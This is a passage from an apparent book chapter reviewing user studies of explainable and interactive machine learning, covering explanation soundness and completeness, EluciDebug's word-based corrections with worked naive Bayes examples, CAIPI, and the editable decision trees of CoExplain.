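The design also favoured completeness. The "low soundness" condition had one misleading sheet, while its flow chart, neighbours, certainty figures and list of inputs were all accurate, so the result applies to a mostly true explanation with one false part. Completeness changed in three ways at once, through the flow chart, the certainty figures and the number of neighbours. Participants paid almost no attention to certainty, and the extra neighbours added more of the same kind of information, so the flow chart probably accounted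 for most of the benefit. Half of the people who consulted it described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other sheet. A more modest conclusion would be that people benefit from an overview.

Soundness and completeness also did not vary independently. A rule that mentions one property out of seven describes the program inaccurately and leaves out most of the properties it used. Some of the harm that the researchers attributed to low soundness may therefore have come from missing information, and the same applies to the imitation tree.

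The scores give some evidence that soundness matters. The true and full version differed from the simplified but full one only in how truthful its song sheet was, and it produced better mental models and far more trust. The researchers also counted it as a mistake to believe that the program followed a single path through one tree. The intermediate version's sheet showed exactly that, so people who believed it lost points.

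The headline finding depends on a comparison in which replacing 100 trees with one property did less damage than removing the flow chart, the certainty figures and ten neighbours. These losses have no common unit, and removing different things could have reversed the result. The study gives designers a good reason to try sound and complete explanations before assuming that people can't cope with them, but it doesn't show that designers can safely sacrifice soundness for completeness.

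### Later tests of truth and detail

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested truthfulness with many more people and much finer control. They showed 200 people line graphs and asked them to predict whether an AI would assign each to class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or valley. The rest of the line had random bumps of about the same size, so people needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to find the right stretch.

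The researchers generated the graphs and answers themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a true explanation would highlight. For some groups, they shifted the highlight so that it covered only part of the right stretch. Everyone had 20 practice graphs with the answers and then 20 test graphs without them. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the right rule |
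|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' predictions were significantly less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. At 70% and below, nobody predicted more than three quarters of the test graphs correctly. Yet 40% of the people at 70% and 37% of those at 55% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with a perfect highlight. These participants had almost nothing that could alert them to a false explanation, unlike the listeners who distrusted the one-property rule, who could compare it with their own ideas about music.

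This is much stronger evidence than the music study gives that untrue explanations can prevent understanding. It does not fully separate soundness from completeness, because a shifted highlight covers irrelevant parts of the line and also misses some of the relevant part. Baer and colleagues also had no group without an explanation, so they could not tell whether a bad highlight was worse than none. Even with the perfect highlight, many people were close to guessing. It showed them where to look, but they had to work out the rule themselves, much as the listeners with the true but partial version had to work out how the trees fitted in.

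Other experiments suggest that leaving things out does less harm when the explanation is tailored to the reader's question. The short answers in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* are sound but incomplete by design. In one example, an office robot fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee. A full explanation gives six reasons, including that a colleague is out and that the robot prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it didn't fetch another person's card, the program gives only two reasons, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one. In the survey about the pancake robot and the drone, people trusted such short answers more, which is the opposite of what the music study might lead one to expect. But they rated the amount of detail in short and full answers about equally well, and in two of the six scenarios they preferred the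 full version. The listeners in the music study had to understand a whole process, for which any omission could matter, while the readers of the short answers had to understand one choice.

The best amount of detail also depends on what the reader already knows. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged a language model's solutions to problems. Some saw only the solution, while others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments for and against the solution. People who could solve the problem themselves did very well with just the summary and seldom accepted a wrong solution. Those who were somewhat familiar with the problem but unsure did best with the arguments for and against. People who had no idea how to solve it did better with any of the explanations than with the solution alone.

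Layout can also affect how much effort an explanation takes to read. In *Less or More* (2025), people chose among a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Explanations slowed them down, but structured explanations took less time and mental effort to read than unstructured text. People were about equally satisfied with both. In Blackwell's terms, a designer can make an explanation a better investment by making it easier to read, without making it less true or less complete.

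### Whether language models give their real reasons

The researchers could compare each sheet with the music recommender's program and see which parts were false. A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, but nobody can easily check the explanation against the model's internal calculations. Researchers can at least check whether the explanation agrees with the answer. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that a large share of models' explanations did not agree with their answers.

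*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. If the explanation reflects what drives the model's behaviour, it should make these predictions more accurate. In the paper's experiments, models' explanations of their own answers did improve observers' predictions.

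This makes the explanations useful, but it does not prove they are sound. Among Baer and colleagues' participants with a perfect highlight, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test graphs correctly, but 11 of those 23 described the wrong rule or none. An explanation can likewise help people predict what a program will do while misdescribing how it works. In the music study, for example, the researchers trained the imitation tree to reproduce the predictions of the 100 trees. It could have done well on a prediction test, but a listener who believed it would still have been wrong about how the program chose her songs.

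## EluciDebug, a classifier that users correct through its explanations

In the music studies, explanations came from a teacher or printed sheets, separate from the controls. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to combine explanations and controls. It sets out principles for explanatory debugging, which Kulesza and others first proposed in 2010, and describes EluciDebug, a program built on those principles. EluciDebug looks like an email client and sorts messages into two folders. It shows the words it relies on, and people correct it by changing those words.

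### The principles and the program

Three of the principles are about explaining and four are about correcting.

| Principle | How EluciDebug follows it |
|---|---|
| Be sound | Shows the words and folder sizes behind each prediction |
| Be complete | Lists every word the classifier knows and its confidence in each prediction |
| Don't overwhelm | Starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Lets users add words, remove them or drag bars to change their importance |
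| Be reversible | Has an undo button with no limit |
| Always honour feedback | Keeps a word correction at full strength as the user labels more messages |
| Show small changes | Marks rises and falls in confidence with arrows, and turns a message grey when its predicted folder changes |

The first three principles conflict with each other. The 2009 email sorter was sound and nearly complete, but it showed users about 6,000 bars. Kulesza and colleagues made the classifier itself smaller instead of hiding most of the bars. EluciDebug chooses the ten words with the highest information gain, a measure of how much a word's presence or absence reduces uncertainty about the right folder, so a complete explanation needs only ten pairs of bars. In the researchers' tests, increasing the number of words from 10 to 50 did not improve accuracy.

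When a user opens a message, EluciDebug displays the words that affected the prediction. Each word has the colour of the folder it makes more likely, and its size depends on how much more likely it is to appear in that folder than in the other. In a message about hockey, for example, "stanley" appears larger than "tiger". Below the words, a chart compares the number of messages in the two folders, and a final line combines both kinds of evidence into a percentage. Before adding a word, a user can type it to see how many messages contain it, a simple form of what-if explanation.

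The principles for correction draw on earlier findings about what discourages people. Users may ignore an explanation if they see no benefit in reading it, so EluciDebug lets them change the important words in the same chart that displays them. The principle of honouring feedback came from Yang and Newman's thermostat study, in which people gave up on a device when their input seemed to have no effect.

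### How a dragged bar changes the classifier

EluciDebug uses multinomial naive Bayes, a version of the method that counts how often each word occurs. Like the earlier email sorter, it multiplies a folder's share of the messages by a probability for each word, but it ignores absent words and so does not have to explain them. The probability of word w in folder c is:

```
                     p(w, c) + F(w, c)
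P(w | c)  =  ---------------------------------
             sum of p(c)  +  sum of F(c)
```

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums cover all the words the classifier knows. The smoothing term, p, is normally 1, as if every word had occurred once more than it did. Without it, a word that had never occurred in a folder would have a probability of zero there and would rule the folder out for any message containing that word. When a user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug increases p for that word and folder, as if the word had occurred there more often.

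Suppose the two folders in the earlier example, Systems and Resumes, each have ten messages, with the same proportions of words as before and no word repeated within a message. In Systems, "server" occurs 5 times, "update" 2 and "interview" 3. In Resumes, the counts are 2, 2 and 5. With every p at 1, the probability of "update" is 3/13, or 0.23, in Systems and 3/12, or 0.25, in Resumes. The message about the overnight update therefore goes to Resumes again, with a probability of 52%.

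If the user now raises the bar for "update" in Systems so that p goes from 1 to 4, the word's probability in that folder becomes (4 + 2) / (6 + 10), or 0.375. The last column of the table shows the result of dragging the bar much further.

| Words in the message | Right folder | p = 1 | p = 4 | p = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| update | Systems | Resumes, 52% | Systems, 60% | Systems, 73% |
| update, interview | Resumes | Resumes, 64% | Resumes, 57% | Resumes, 58% |
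| server | Systems | Systems, 65% | Systems, 60% | Resumes, 56% |

The moderate change sorts all three messages correctly. The large change misfiles the message about the server, which doesn't contain "update". The word probabilities in a folder must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. A correction can therefore still have side effects, as it did in the older program. But EluciDebug would turn the server message grey, and the user could undo the change and try a smaller one.

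Her correction would fade if EluciDebug left p alone while she labelled more messages. Suppose both folders grow to ten times their size with the same mix of words. With p still at 4, the probability of "update" in Systems is 24/106, almost the same as 21/93 in Resumes, and the classifier is back to guessing. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing p along with F. Here p becomes 40, the word's probability stays at 0.375, and the update message stays in Systems at 60%. (When the mix of words changes, the calculation is less tidy, because the program can't generally keep both the ratio for each word and the ratio of the totals fixed.)

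Statisticians usually want a smoothing term's influence to shrink as data accumulates, so that evidence can outweigh an initial guess. EluciDebug gives up this safeguard so that the user's adjustments keep their effect. If she was wrong about the word "update", no number of labelled messages will correct the classifier, and she has to notice the mistake herself.

### Hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had taken no more than an introductory programming course. Forty used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word corrections, so they could teach it only by moving messages into folders. Everyone started with five labelled messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

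The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision and recall and was also used for AutoCoder. If a classifier puts 100 messages in the hockey folder and 80 of them are about hockey, its precision is 0.8. If there are 160 hockey messages altogether, it has found half of them, so its recall is 0.5.

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3
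   = 0.62
```

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their average is, so a classifier scores low if it files only the few messages it is sure of or if it files everything under hockey.

| Average result | Full EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1, selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

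On average, people with the full program removed 7.4 of its ten original words, added 34.5 and adjusted the bars 18.3 times. They rated their version as more helpful than the other group rated theirs (4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3) and did not report a heavier workload. One person in the other group complained that there was "no way to highlight key words/terms".

Gain per action tends to be higher for people who stop early, because the first corrections usually help most. People with the full program took about 108 actions, compared with 182 for those who could only label messages. But Kulesza and colleagues also compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, up to 100, and found that the label-only group was never ahead and caught up by labelling far more messages.

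For the last row of the table, the researchers retrained the classifiers using every word in the messages that people had labelled, as many text classifiers do. Scores for the group that could only label messages rose from 0.77 to 0.94, with no extra work from the participants. The ten-word limit, which made EluciDebug easy to explain, had held that group's classifiers back.

This analysis used people's labels but not their changes to the words. For people with the full program, an ordinary classifier trained on their roughly 47 labels scored 0.87, about the same as the 0.85 they got after also editing the words. Their edits may therefore have done little more than make up for the small vocabulary. The researchers did not test a classifier that combined all the words with people's edits, which might have done better than either.

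The experiment is good evidence that word corrections help when examples are scarce. Someone who sets up a folder for a new project can't label 182 messages about it, but she can name a few words that will appear in them. When she has plenty of messages and can label each one quickly, labels and a full vocabulary work better. Kulesza and colleagues reached much the same conclusion and suggested combining the two approaches. They also noticed that the word controls seemed to discourage labelling. Three people with the full program labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

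### What people understood

After the task, everyone saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and learned that a classifier had been trained only on these. They predicted how it would sort 12 new messages and gave their reasons. A researcher who did not know which group each person was in graded only the reasons. People who had used the full program averaged 15.8 points out of 24, 52% more than the others, who averaged 10.4.

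Most of this difference came from one kind of question. Both groups did well when an obvious word decided the answer. When the deciding word was unrelated to the sport and just happened to occur in the training messages, people who had used the full program scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. But only the first group had a chart of important words during the test, and it included such words. The scores therefore show that people could read the chart and believed it, which is useful, but not that they had formed a better mental model. A fairer test would have given the chart to both groups or to neither.

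Neither group understood the role of folder size. People who used the full program scored 1.8 out of 8 on these questions and the others scored 0.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most people in both groups got none right. EluciDebug had explained folder size with every prediction, but the two folders started out equal in size, so people may have seen few cases in which it mattered.

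The gap in their knowledge could mislead them later. In the worked example, suppose the user has made the moderate change, and Resumes then grows to twice the size of Systems while the word probabilities stay the same. The update message and the server message now both go to Resumes, each with a probability of 57%. If she thinks only words count, she may drag "update" even higher. Setting p = 18 would return the update message to Systems, but it would also raise the server message's probability of going to Resumes to 71%.

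Kulesza and colleagues also reported that people who understood their classifier better tended to make it more accurate. The correlation was weak (0.28) and was calculated across both groups combined. People with the full program did better on both measures, and those differences alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3 even if understanding made no difference within either group. A separate correlation for each group would have been more informative.

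The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the word corrections, because the full version added both at once. People may have learned from the explanations what to change, or the word controls alone may have been enough, since anyone who follows sport can name some hockey words without knowing anything about naive Bayes.

### Explanations without corrections, and corrections without explanations

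In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback separately on the same kind of messages. In their first experiment, 178 people reviewed 20 predictions by a naive Bayes classifier that had learned from only 16 messages and was right 76.5% of the time. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the labels, and some chose three words the classifier should use.

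The researchers applied the feedback afterwards. Word corrections raised accuracy to 86.2% on average, and labels raised it to 83.6%. Seeing explanations changed these improvements by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is the best evidence that the corrections rather than the explanations made EluciDebug's users more efficient. It isn't conclusive, because highlighting three words explains much less than EluciDebug did, and people could not watch the classifier respond and try again.

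Explanations that highlighted words made people more frustrated with the classifier and less trusting of it, which was reasonable given how often it chose poor words. Being able to give feedback reduced the frustration. In a second experiment, with a classifier that was right 94.4% of the time, explanations no longer caused frustration. However, people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither suggested words nor saw explanations.

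Word corrections can also fail to help. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a classifier of film reviews. For each of 56 words, participants saw how removing the word would change the classifier's F1 on a sample of 100 reviews, then decided whether to keep the word. The average F1 on that sample rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews it went from 0.774 to 0.763, not a significant change. The participants had fitted the classifier to the sample. In 97,200 simulated runs with other data and algorithms, Wu and colleagues again found no general benefit.

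These results are compatible because the classifiers differed in how much they had learned and in what people could change. The film classifier had learned from 400 labelled reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases, which people could only remove. EluciDebug had learned from 10 messages and the classifier in the 2020 experiment from 16, and people could add words to both. A person's knowledge of English helps a classifier much more when it has learned from very few examples than when it has already learned the obvious words.

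A correction may even repeat information the classifier has already taken from its training data. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) describes how this happens when a program shows people results from that data before asking for their opinion. Suppose "canadian" occurs mostly in hockey messages by chance. A user sees its tall bar, agrees that the word sounds like hockey and drags the bar higher. The program then counts the same few messages twice, once as data and once as the user's advice. The paper proposes modelling how the display influences people in order to estimate what they knew independently.

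People can also reject evidence that is sound but looks wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of the word "problems", which predicts a positive opinion in product reviews, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. Someone who saw this in EluciDebug's chart would probably delete the word or reverse its bars. The program would apply the correction and become less accurate.

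Users may not notice the damage. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, told people that a classifier was learning from their feedback, but it never changed. It used naive Bayes to decide whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks, and was right 80% of the time. In two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, some participants edited its list of the five most important words, others only corrected its answers and rated the words, and a third group gave no feedback. All three groups thought it became more accurate over time. Editing the words had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy.

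A third experiment, in which 107 people checked a program that found faces in photographs, had the opposite result. Everyone's estimates of accuracy fell over time, and people who redrew the program's boxes thought it had changed more for the worse than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. According to the abstract, giving feedback also lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this experiment, but neither difference was statistically significant. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a box draws attention to an obvious error, whereas choosing words is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a guess. Either way, people's sense that a program is improving is poor evidence that their corrections work.

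### Correcting a neural network

In EluciDebug, a bar in the explanation corresponds directly to a number in the classifier, so changing one changes the other. A neural network has no such number for a word or an object in a picture. It may have millions of weights, and each can affect its response to many inputs.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) cited EluciDebug and extended the idea to other kinds of model. Teso and Kersting called the general approach explanatory interactive learning and their program CAIPI. In each round, CAIPI picks an item whose label would be informative, predicts the label and explains the prediction. The user corrects whatever is wrong, and the program retrains.

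The explanations come from LIME, a method that works with any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of an item, for instance by removing words, and records how the predictions change. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and shows the parts of the item with the largest weights.

CAIPI asks for a corrected explanation only when a prediction is right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a network recognises a photograph of a boot, but only because every boot photograph in its training data has a grey square in one corner. An ordinary label can't fix this, since the network already gives the right answer. The user marks the square as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds copies of the photograph with squares of random shades, all labelled as boots. The square no longer helps to predict the label, so the network has to learn from other features.

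Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing in ten categories. In the training pictures, the shade of a small square depended on the category, and in the test pictures it was random. A network trained without corrections was right 48% of the time. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%.

Another technique, from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, changes how the network learns and leaves the data alone. In simplified form, training minimises this quantity:

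```
prediction errors
  + λ × sum over the parts marked irrelevant of
        (change in output for a small change in that part)²
```

The second line penalises the network for being sensitive to anything the user has marked, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This gave an accuracy of 85% on the clothing pictures, and CAIPI did slightly better with several altered copies of each picture.

Both techniques use corrections to influence training instead of letting users edit weights directly, which weakens two of EluciDebug's principles. LIME only approximates the network, so its explanations are less sound, and a user may correct a fault the network doesn't have. There is also no guarantee that training will honour a correction. In one of Teso and Kersting's tests, a classifier badly suited to the rule they were teaching hardly responded to corrections.

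They also simulated the user, who always marked every irrelevant part correctly. In their only study with people, which concerned trust, seventeen students watched a program learn a simple rule about small pictures. The predictions were always the same, but the explanations differed. Without explanations, 35% believed the program had learned the right rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they did not.

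Real users seem able to give good corrections, at least on easy material. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 713 people to review boxes that a program had supposedly drawn around faces in blurred photographs. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. Their corrections were generally satisfactory, and it made little difference whether they saw most of the program's errors early or late. Because the program was fictitious, the study couldn't test whether the corrections would have improved a real one. People may also disagree more about which words matter in a message than about where a face is.

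Theorists have studied how imperfect correction affects learning. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025), which traces feature feedback back to 1990, belongs to a line of work that proves limits on how many mistakes a program will make while learning from such feedback. Some of these results allow for a teacher who occasionally breaks the rules, and the limit then rises with the number of lapses.

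Pointing out the relevant feature may not be enough to correct a robot, because the user also has to show it what to do about that feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature it is unsure about, such as a nearby person or laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. The explanation shows the user what the robot hasn't learned, and she corrects it through her movements.

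### Rules that people can rewrite

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came closest to restoring EluciDebug's direct link between explanation and model. One of its authors, Brian Lim, had studied Laksa with Dey. The paper's program, CoExplain, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and displays the tree as a flowchart. A user can change a threshold, add a test or rearrange the branches, and CoExplain then converts the edited tree back into an equivalent network. On request, it also suggests improvements based on the training data, and the user can set how far these suggestions may depart from the edited tree.

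The imitation tree in the 2013 music study misrepresented the recommender. CoExplain's trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of predictions. Its explanations become sound partly because the program rebuilds the network to match a tree once a user edits it.

Forty-three people used the program to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it by hand, and a third could also ask for suggestions. Chen and colleagues gave everyone guideline rules as background knowledge, but trained the original networks on data that followed a different pattern, to give people a reason to disagree with the networks.

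| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data that fit the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

People who could edit were also much better at predicting what the network would do. Without the tree in front of them, they were right 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the task and the group, compared with 61% to 67% for people who could only read. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, since people remember what they produce better than what they read. A simpler possible explanation is that the editors were predicting rules they had written themselves ("I know the rule well because I created it," one said), while the readers had to learn rules that conflicted with what they had just been taught.

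When users' edits conflicted with the data, the networks became less accurate on their original task and more accurate on the one described in the guidelines. The experiment's guidelines were correct by design, but in practice a user with a mistaken theory of heart disease could make a network less accurate just as easily, and would still find its behaviour understandable.

Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling, much as the EluciDebug experiment had. On the heart disease task, they estimated that a network would need 148 labelled cases to match the guidelines as well as CoExplain did, and that a person would take about 16 minutes to label them. The labels in this comparison came from the guideline rules, so people would probably have needed longer.

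CoExplain works because its problems are small, with four or five named attributes each and trees of at most four levels of tests. Pictures and recordings have no such attributes, so a program would first have to extract some. Chen and colleagues did this for heart traces, using measurements that doctors already have names for, such as the duration of one part of the heartbeat. The phone that mistook a radio for a conversation might extract the number of voices, or whether its owner's voice is among them. She could put either into a rule far more easily than spectral entropy.

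Larger models would produce trees that nobody could read or edit. Chen and colleagues propose dividing such a model into parts that people can correct one at a time, but have not tested this. They also tried having a language model read the tree and suggest changes in response to a typed request. The tree still determines what the network does, so the user can check a suggestion before accepting it. If she instead typed her correction into a language model's instructions, she would have no comparable way to check whether the model had followed it.
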